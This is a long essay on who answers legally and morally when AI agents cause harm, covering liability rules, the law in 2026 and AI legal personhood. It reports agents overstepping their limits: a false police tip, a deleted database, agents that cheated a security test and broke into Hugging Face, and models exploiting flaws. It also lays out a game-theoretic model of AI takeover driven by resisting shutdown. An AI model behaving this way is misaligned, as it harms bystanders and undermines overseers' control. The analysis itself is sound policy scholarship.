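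If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned a man who lived on that street. He would have had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to suspect that software was involved. He could have complained about the police, but they would have acted in good faith on what looked like a witness's report. The only record connecting the tip to a model was in Anthropic's transcripts, so nobody could have started to put things right until Anthropic checked them.

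A duty to report incidents would have solved only a small part of this. The GDPR, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities after learning of it. A similar deadline would have cut the time between discovery and the call to the police from nine days to three, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. Outsiders also need companies to check what their agents send. A daily list of the forms that Anthropic's agents had submitted to government websites would probably have revealed the tip within a day or two. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

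### What a deployer has to set up beforehand

To contest what an agent did, people first need to be able to reach a human. An agent that e-mails a guesthouse or fills in a form should leave an address where a human answers, or a registered number that leads to one. If the police form had included such an address, the department could have asked about the tip in July. If the company behind an agent has disappeared, the firm that hosts the agent should have to answer messages sent to the address and be able to switch the agent off.

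That person needs a record of what happened, kept for as long as people can complain. If Ana has 13 months to dispute a payment but the travel company deletes its action logs after 30 days, she can't prove her case once the logs are gone. Sofia needs access to the entry about her work experience, but not to the other 59 applications.

The person also needs the power to reverse the act, which often depends on choices made before the agent acted. Ana's agent can book a refundable room when the price is similar. The Lisbon hotel can hold its rejections for three days, and a booking platform can suspend an account before deleting it. Nobody can take back a tip to the police once a detective has acted on it, so a human should approve such messages before an agent sends them.

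Finally, the deployer must have a deadline that fits the decision, such as hours for a room tonight or a few days for a job the hotel is about to fill. The deployer should also lose something if it misses the deadline. American credit card law does this by letting the customer withhold the disputed amount until the card company has finished investigating.

Giving the complainant a provisional win is risky when it harms someone else. Kaminski and Urban also discuss the American law under which websites take down material after a copyright complaint. People have used false complaints under this law to silence critics, and AI agents could send them by the thousand at almost no cost. A provisional refund of 40 euros does little damage if Ana turns out to be wrong, but a dishonest hotel could use provisional removals to hide every bad review. Before anyone takes down a guest's review, the guest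 should get the complaint and a chance to answer it.

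## Who answers when an agent does harm

The Lisbon hotel uses an AI agent to run its heating and hot water as cheaply as possible. At three o'clock one morning, when electricity is cheap, the agent heats the water to 70 degrees to kill bacteria in the pipes, as human plumbers sometimes do. Nobody has warned the guests, and one of them, Tomás, badly burns his arm in the shower. A refund or a review of the agent's decision won't undo the burn, so somebody has to bear the loss.

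Everyone and everything that contributed to the burn is causally responsible for it, including the agent, the company that built it, the manager who bought it and even Tomás, who turned on the tap. Moral responsibility falls only on people whom others can fairly blame. Legal responsibility falls on whoever the law punishes or requires to pay.

Causing harm, being to blame for it and having to pay for it often don't go together. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but hardly anyone would blame her. A taxi company may have to pay a cyclist whom its driver injured, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A hotel manager's job includes knowing how hot the showers can get, so if one scalds a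 guest, she can't avoid blame by saying she never thought about it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, then runs into a child. The argument that nobody may be responsible for such accidents goes roughly like this:

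1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator has it if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer has it if the machine is faulty.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither of them can predict or check everything it will do.
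4. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap.

The third premise needs some revision to fit AI agents, since most language models stop learning when their training ends. But the makers of the hotel's agent still can't predict everything it does, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to choose 70 degrees and its behaviour also depends on the pages and messages it reads. The fourth premise is less convincing in this case. The hotel could have prevented the burn by fitting a valve that limits the temperature at the shower, without anyone watching the agent all night.

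Many critics reject the first premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares people who deploy AI to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure, but knew the risk and chose to drive. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) likewise traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate a task to the system. The hotel manager couldn't know which night the water would be too hot, but she knew that hot water burns people.

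This reply doesn't close every gap, as the chapter with the epileptic driver concedes, because people may be unable to foresee a harm. If the agent had tried to lower the hotel's bill by breaking into the electricity company's computers, the manager could fairly have said a few years ago that she had never heard of such a thing. She would find that harder to say after the incidents of 2026, and each incident that companies report makes the next easier to foresee.

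Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to say when they occur. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce its risks and it injures bystanders, she is obviously to blame for her carelessness, even though she couldn't predict or control what it did. So a gap can arise only when everyone took due care. But people who cause accidents with ordinary machines despite taking due care aren't to blame either, and it is unclear what the machine's autonomy adds.

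A defender of the gap could point to another of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A manufacturer that knowingly sold an ordinary lift with this fault would be to blame, whereas a learning lift can't improve without making mistakes. This difference is real, but the manufacturer knew that some mistakes would happen, much as a drug company knows that a few patients will react badly, and others can judge whether accepting that risk was reasonable.

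Even if no one could fairly be blamed, Tomás could still be compensated. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and so concludes that manufacturers can't fairly be liable for what they couldn't control. Königs separates blame from the duty to pay for damage, and doubts that this duty always requires blame. Matthias also mentions that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

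Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs can't accept that responsibility gaps exist and then decline to worry about them, because a responsibility gap is by definition a problem. This dispute is mostly about words, since Königs had already allowed for such a definition and would then deny that there are any gaps.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on. According to Kiener, people who cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owe the victim an answer, even if they did nothing wrong. They should explain what happened and what precautions they took, and perhaps apologise. After an accident with an AI-driven lorry, engineers, testers,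 interface designers and the user might all owe the victim an answer. This seems close to what Tomás will experience, as the hotel sends him to the developer and the developer sends him back.

### Blaming the nearest person

If the agent had asked Marta, on night duty at reception, to approve a "pipe maintenance cycle" before it heated the water, and she had clicked yes, the hotel might blame her for the burn. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology.

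Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed "human error", and the operators had made things worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks even though a pipe kept clogging.

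In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, since she had reportedly been watching a video. But Uber had designed a job in which a person watches a machine that nearly always works, and people are known to be bad at staying alert in such jobs.

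Elish's argument is a reason to be wary of approval steps, even those that protect people from serious mistakes by AI agents. Marta's click shows only that someone was on duty unless her screen included the 70-degree figure, she had some way to tell that guests might shower at that hour, and she could have refused. The hotel should check all three before blaming her.

### What the victim has to prove

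Tomás could rely on four rules of liability, though not all of them are available everywhere:

| Rule | What he must prove | Who pays | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's lack of reasonable care caused the burn | Whoever was careless | Everyone may have been careful, and carelessness is hard to prove |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the hotel wrongfully burned him in the course of that work | The hotel | Software can't commit a wrong in law |
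| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the burn | The manufacturer | "Defect" is hard to define for an agent, and many losses don't count |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the burn | Whoever the law names, such as the owner | It may discourage useful agents, and covers only the risks the law lists |

Negligence law suits AI fairly well because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, repeats a legal handbook's remark that in negligence "conduct is everything". Tomás doesn't have to show that anybody meant to burn him, but he must show what a careful hotel or developer would have done differently, and the hotel and developer hold most of the evidence for that.

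*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard under which courts would examine a system's design rather than its outputs, which most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess. A developer would meet the standard if its system required confirmation before consequential actions and, for long-running agents, also kept logs showing when the agent drifted from its task. A court can easily check whether the hotel's agent had these safeguards. But a developer could satisfy a badly written version of the standard by having the agent ask Marta to approve everything.

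Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is enough if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under negligence, victims bear the loss themselves when everyone has been careful. Negligence also does little to make companies consider how often they should use a risky agent. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) summarises the economic theory that both negligence and strict liability encourage care, while strict liability also affects how much of the activity people carry on. A careful hotel that heats its water to 70 degrees every night instead of once a month creates about thirty times the risk, but under negligence it might never pay for the added risk.

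Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. But American courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, so Tomás would have to show that a safer design was worth having, which is close to proving negligence. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. An agent that behaves sensibly 9,999 times out of 10,000 may not be defective, even if the remaining case put someone in hospital.

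The law often applies strict liability to dangerous animals. Farrar describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Unowned systems are foxes if they do little harm and wolves if they could do a lot. Giving a system a new tool can change its category. The hotel's agent would be a Pomeranian while it only adjusts the radiators, but perhaps a pit bull once it controls the hot water.

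### Agents without intentions

Some laws depend on what the defendant knew or intended. An American politician who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a newspaper's AI agent falsely reports that a politician committed a crime, there may be no person who knew the report was false, and the newspaper might escape liability for a story that would have cost it heavy damages if a reporter had invented it.

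Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this. The law could treat an AI program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever they intended. Neither idea is new. Contract law, for example, already disregards what the parties privately intended.

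Ayres and Balkin argue that rules about intention exist mainly to protect human freedom. A journalist who fears a lawsuit over every honest mistake might drop a true story. Software has no such fears, so there is no reason to give it the same protection. That seems right, but the company behind the software can fear lawsuits. If it had to pay for too many errors, it might stop its chatbot from answering questions about politicians, and readers would lose accurate answers too. A reasonable care standard is a sensible compromise because it doesn't make the company pay for every false sentence. For libel, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the designers chose training data carefully, filtered and tested outputs, and fixed problems as they appeared.

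They also hold that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent. This principle is more demanding than their libel example. If a human plumber employed by the hotel had carelessly overheated the water, the hotel would have to pay Tomás, however carefully it had chosen the plumber. But if a court asks only whether the hotel chose its software carefully, the hotel benefits from replacing the plumber. Courts would better uphold the principle by asking whether the act would have been careless had a person done it.

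Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would attribute the conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

### Is it like an employee?

On this approach, the law would treat the agent much like an employee. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that any other rule would give companies a terrible incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software, which would be cheaper and would also free the companies from liability for mistakes. The rule is also simple for victims, since Tomás knows which hotel he stayed in but may never find out who trained the model.

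A hotel can't retrain a language model the way it can train and discipline a plumber, but it can choose a different product or ask the developer to cover its losses. A large hotel chain might get such a promise, but a guesthouse will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. That is a good reason to let victims claim against the developer as well, but not to take away their claim against the hotel.

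The comparison with employees also fits poorly when an agent does something no employee would do, such as resetting a mail server to delete one e-mail. Employers usually don't have to pay for harm that employees cause while acting entirely for their own purposes, as when a driver takes the company van on a private trip. An AI agent has no private purposes, so courts should be slow to accept this excuse from a deployer.

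Because Ana is a consumer rather than a business, the travel company should pay if her booking agent harms a stranger through no fault of hers. Similarly, someone who takes a taxi doesn't answer for the driver's mistakes.

Agency law expects more of human agents with special skills. Kolt suggests that AI agents built for a particular field might similarly have to meet a higher standard than general-purpose agents doing the same work. But large developers might then avoid specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that build less reliable ones. Judging all agents by the work they do would avoid this problem. For example, a general-purpose chatbot that runs a boiler should meet the same standard as an agent built to run boilers.

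All of this assumes that someone is in the employer's position. *Machines Without Principals* treats today's machines as instruments of people and companies, but warns that fully autonomous ones may be quite different.

### When the deployer has little to lose

Imagine a small firm that runs a hot-water agent for guesthouses. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will cause a burn costing $100,000. A safety check that costs $300 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the cost, would fall by $800, from $1,000 to $200 a year, so the check is worth paying for.

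But the firm has only $10,000. If it causes a burn, it loses that much and goes bankrupt, and the victim bears the other $90,000. The firm's expected loss is $100 without the check and $20 with it. The check saves the firm only $80, so a firm that cares only about money will skip it. Under strict liability, the check would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $37,500 to lose.

A negligence rule doesn't solve the problem. Even if making the check freed the firm from all liability, it would save the firm only $100, which is less than $300. A higher damages award wouldn't help either, because the firm can't pay the existing one.

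Compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that covers the whole $100,000 has to charge about $1,000 a year if the firm skips the check and $200 if it makes it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The firm then pays $500 in total with the check and $1,000 without it, so it makes the check. The insurance has to be compulsory because no firm would voluntarily pay $1,000 to cover an expected loss of $100. The insurer must also be able to tell which firms make the check, because a firm that is charged the same premium either way saves nothing by being careful. Reliable logs would help insurers a great deal with this.

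Making the developer liable can have the same effect. If 500 such firms use one developer's agent, the expected harm is $500,000 a year without the check and $100,000 with it. Even if the check still costs $300 per firm, the developer spends $150,000 to avoid $400,000 in liability. If it can build the check into the software once, it may spend much less.

The developer can't take some precautions, such as fitting a valve in a particular shower. If the developer alone had to pay for the harm, the firm using the agent would have no reason to fit one. It is better to let the victim claim the full amount from either company, and have the two divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. The developer would then have a reason to demand proof of the valve, or of insurance, before selling its agent to a firm that has only $10,000.

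### The law at the end of 2026

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This rules out the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap.

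The law changes less than it seems to. When the law was still a bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defence. Air Canada had tried a similar defence in the Moffatt case and lost. Victims must still prove every element of their claim. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about the AI system, but the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

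The exception for foreseeability could revive Matthias's argument. Although a company can't argue that its agent acted by itself, it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Whether this succeeds will depend largely on how precisely courts describe the harm. Hardly anyone could foresee that this agent would choose 70 degrees on that particular night, but anyone could foresee that software controlling hot water might burn someone. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and if courts keep to that, the exception should stay narrow.

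The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It settles the old dispute by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. The developer of the hotel's agent could therefore owe Tomás compensation for his burn even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. They must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective.

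The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the extra 40 euros that Ana's agent spent. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. It could matter a good deal when an agent behaves in ways that even its makers didn't expect.

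The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal has been withdrawn, as AIhub notes, so a claim that the hotel was careless still depends on each country's law.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued, among other things, that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected these defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In 2025, by contrast, an American court dismissed a radio host's libel suit over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT had shown users warnings that it could make mistakes.

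Schneier estimates that Google could produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That assumes a summary for every search, and most errors are harmless. But at that scale, the German rule, if it stands, could force Google to make its summaries much more accurate or show fewer of them. Schneier would welcome better accuracy, and mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google over a summary that falsely described the musician as a sex offender.

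Regulators have mostly said that existing law applies, as the CMA did in its guidance to British businesses. In September 2024 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Both statements concern companies that break consumer protection rules. Neither covers how a court should divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

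### PocketOS and Hugging Face

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. A company that deploys such an agent itself is both deployer and victim, so vicarious liability is useless to it because it would be suing itself. The new EU directive wouldn't help either, since it compensates only people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes.

That leaves negligence and the contract with the supplier. A court would probably ask why the agent could delete the database without confirmation, who gave it that access, and whether there was a separate backup. The supplier and its customer may each have been careless, and the supplier's terms may limit what it has to pay. But contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, as the law firm that PYMNTS cites points out. Customers who lost their own records could still sue, and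 a deployer in California couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

Hugging Face, by contrast, hadn't deployed anything when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test in July 2026, got onto the internet and broke into its systems. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure of the answer, and that is true of criminal law. American hacking law requires intentional access, and the intrusion surprised the people running the test. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would supply the missing intention, but punishing people for something they neither intended nor foresaw is hard to justify.

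It seems too pessimistic about compensation. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and designed the test, so it was the only developer and deployer. A company that tests whether AI agents can break into computers can foresee that they might break into the wrong one. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's containment fell short of reasonable care and that this failure caused its losses. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI hadn't put the agents on the market. Strict liability would suit the case best, since Hugging Face gained nothing from the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

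Farrar presents the intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, in which a dangerous system has no accountable owner. It looks more like a pit bull that escaped its yard, because everyone knows the system belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI can also afford to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to contain its systems better. A two-person start-up with $10,000 in the bank would have much less reason to, and should have to buy insurance before running the same test.

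## Agents that act for themselves

An AI agent without a principal keeps acting although no identifiable person directs it or is responsible for it. Its victims therefore have nobody to sue, whereas they could sue even a start-up with $10,000 in the bank. The owner may abandon the agent, as when a travel company goes bankrupt and leaves its servers running. The agent may also earn enough to cover its own costs. If it rents servers for 30 euros a day and sells travel plans at 2 euros each, 15 customers a day will keep it running after its owner has lost interest. Or its builders may deliberately give up the power to change it or turn it off.

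None of this makes the agent a legal person. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties in one's own name, and only legislators and courts can confer it. It is separate from consciousness, which means having experiences, and from moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake. A company can own property and sue people, though nobody thinks it feels anything. A dog can't own property, although it feels pain and most people think this matters morally.

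The idea of a legal person that isn't human is old. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, mention a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, the traditional source of the view that a monastery could hold certain rights as a fictional person, though it had no soul. People disagree about whether AI will ever have anything like a soul. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI with some inner experience would exist within ten years. A guesthouse owner waiting for 590 euros from an agent doesn't need to settle that question, but does need to know whether the agent has the money and whether a court can seize it.

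### How independent real agents have been

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media in 2024, is perhaps the best-known AI agent with its own money, although the money legally belonged to a person because the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled its wallet. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a joke cryptocurrency it promoted was briefly worth more than $1 billion.

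Some simpler programs have been much more independent. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to alter its core programs, which have run on a public blockchain ever since. The US government put them on a sanctions list, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that they weren't anyone's property, because nobody could own or control them. These programs aren't AI agents, because they only follow fixed rules and don't plan.

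Courts can also find a defendant when an organization's founders have tried to leave no one to sue. The founders of a trading platform handed control of it to Ooki DAO, a group made up of the anonymous holders of a digital token. A US regulator sued the token holders as a group and delivered the court papers through the platform's help chat and online forum. No one appeared in court to defend the case, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of about $640,000.

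An AI agent that combined Truth Terminal's abilities with Tornado Cash's independence would be new, but it may not be far off. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report in which Anthropic's researchers concluded that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

### A bundle that legislators can split

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personality. Under the orthodox theory, a person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. The bundle theory, which Liebman credits to the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, treats personality as a cluster of separate capacities, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being liable. A child, for example, can own a house but can't make a binding contract to sell it.

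The bundle theory is more useful here because it lets a legislator give an agent some capacities and withhold others. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023), a book chapter that applies the theory to AI, takes no side on whether AI systems should be persons. It separates debates about the moral value of AI from debates about its responsibility for harm and its role in commerce. A legislator could, for commercial reasons, let an agent hold a bank account without deciding its moral value.

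Most proposals fall under one of four positions:

| Position | What the agent can do in its own name | Who pays a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | Nothing | The people behind it |
| Duties without rights | Break or obey the law | The people behind it |
| Limited person | Hold a fund, make contracts for a stated purpose, be sued | The fund and an insurer |
| Holder of private-law rights | Own property, make contracts for its own ends, sue and be sued | The agent, from its own wealth |

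The appeal court in Amazon's case against Perplexity took the first position when it called a shopping agent a tool and not a person. This view works well as long as somebody is directing the agent. Law-following AI takes the second position, because it would give agents legal duties but no property.

The European Parliament considered the third position in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to look into making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

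### Solum's trustee

Kolt still calls Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) the seminal article on the subject. Solum thought that no program of the time deserved serious consideration as a legal person, but raised the question of AI personhood to find out which arguments about machine intelligence make a practical difference.

Solum imagined software that begins by advising a human trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. The trustee gets used to following the advice, and eventually somebody setting up a trust leaves out the human, who charges fees and might steal. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, which revisits Solum's essay a quarter-century later, describes the question as what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee.

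One objection is that software can't be held responsible. A trustee who mismanages the money has to make good the loss, and one who steals it goes to prison. Solum answered that insurance could cover the losses, and that a program wouldn't need to be deterred from theft because it would never attempt it. His answer about losses still works, but his answer about theft is less convincing than it was in 1992, when programs did what someone had written down. Anthropic has since reported its models getting around fees and exploiting software flaws.

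The other objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Markets change in ways the trust's founder never foresaw. A trustee may also face moral choices, such as whether to pay for one child's medical treatment out of money meant for three, or legal ones, such as whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum proposed starting with simple trusts that leave little to discretion and handing the hard decisions to a human. This is sensible, but the more decisions go to the human, the more that human looks like the real trustee. The objection about responsibility has not weakened since 1992, but the one about judgment has, because today's models can at least discuss the medical case intelligently.

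Solum's other thought experiment, in which an AI claims constitutional rights, raises the question of moral status, or whether the AI matters for its own sake. An AI would not need moral status to manage someone's savings as a trustee.

### A company with nobody in it

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law already lets software act much like a person. The method takes four steps:

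1. A woman sets up a limited liability company with herself as its only member, or owner.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program and its computers to the company.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The program isn't a legal person, but it controls a company that can still own property, make contracts and sue. Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule and that, if it can't, two such companies could own each other. Critics such as Matthew Scherer reply that legislators never meant companies to operate without members and that courts would stop this. They may be right, but the dispute matters less than it seems, since a company with one human member who never overrules the program would behave the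 same way.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted Bayern's argument in 2018 and was alarmed by it. LoPucki warned that such entities would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is the biggest advantage. A program could also trade under a company name without anyone realising it was a program. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another that wants its fees. Hidden control has since become a worse problem in the United States, where in March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who owns them.

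LoPucki's warning also applies to human criminals, who have long hidden behind shell companies. But when investigators trace who controls one of these companies, they usually find a person with something to lose.

### Trade or war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) take the fourth position in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They want to give advanced AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, for the unusual reason that they think this would make humans safer. They have in mind systems that are roughly as capable as people and pursue goals their owners don't share.

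At present such a system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI can't pursue its goals once the company has shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an AI attack includes anything that would permanently disempower humans. The AI's payoff comes first:

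| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

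Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted helps only if the payoffs allow it. Such a right in effect transfers part of the 5,000 that humans gain from a successful attack to an AI that submits. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer submission, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both conditions, but if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both.

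Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each enforceable trade gives both sides 3, and a side that breaks its promise gets only 2 because a court makes it pay. An attack could win 5,000, but it ends the game, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001.

### Enforcement, bargaining power and goals

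Salib and Goldstein admit that no court could enforce a promise not to attack, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small trades, but only while humans keep the law that protects those trades. To show that humans plausibly might keep it, they point out that foreign companies have secure contract rights in countries where they can't vote. But foreign companies also have governments that can retaliate, while an AI would have to rely on humans noticing how much they gain from trading with it.

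The number of trades also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each trade is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 3 divided by that fraction, which exceeds 5,000 only when the fraction is below 0.06%. The two sides could therefore discount the future by nearly 20% a year if they traded daily, but by only about 3% if they traded weekly, unless the trades kept growing in value. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has little reason to be that patient.

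Even with contract rights, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should choose it only if it is 99.9% sure the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become astronomical, which would make peace fairly safe. They would also grant the rights early, while humans could still easily control the AI, because that sacrifice would signal that humans mean to cooperate.

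Peace doesn't guarantee humans a good deal, because each side's bargaining power depends on how it would do in a war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so each would prefer any deal that gives it more. If the AI instead has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72% from a war and humans 8%, so both sides might accept a peace that leaves humans with 9%.

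Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they explain with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI that is better than people at everything might likewise hire them to look after its servers if it is short of computer chips. But if it is short of energy, feeding people uses up energy it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to let them starve.

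Their model also assumes that the AI has lasting goals and acts as a single player. Ana's agent only has to book one hotel room by Friday, so it has no use for 1,667 trades. A million copies of a model may not act together. Humans don't either, since the company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. There is some encouraging evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is indirect, because humans can't copy themselves or double their abilities in a year, as an AI might.

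Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, and would impose duties such as not buying weapons or political influence. They concede that rights would make no difference with an AI strong enough to defeat humanity with little loss to itself, and would add little safety with one that humans can easily control. Their argument therefore supports preparing for future agents between these two extremes, but not giving bank accounts to today's booking agents.

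### Shields and empty pockets

Hoel and Aguirre think that almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, until the "rights monster" had disempowered humans. They would require every AI system to be controlled by a natural person. Salib and Goldstein also fear human disempowerment, but expect it to come from leaving AI without rights. Nobody can settle this dispute with today's evidence, but the legal objections to AI personality are easier to test.

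The most practical objection to legal personality is that it would protect the companies behind the agents. Suppose the developer of the hotel's hot-water agent makes the agent a legal person with $10,000 of its own. A guest with a $100,000 burn would again get only $10,000, and the developer would owe nothing. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, reports that many scholars want to make the AI itself liable because it is so hard to tell which human to blame, but this guest would be better off facing that difficulty than being limited to the agent's $10,000.

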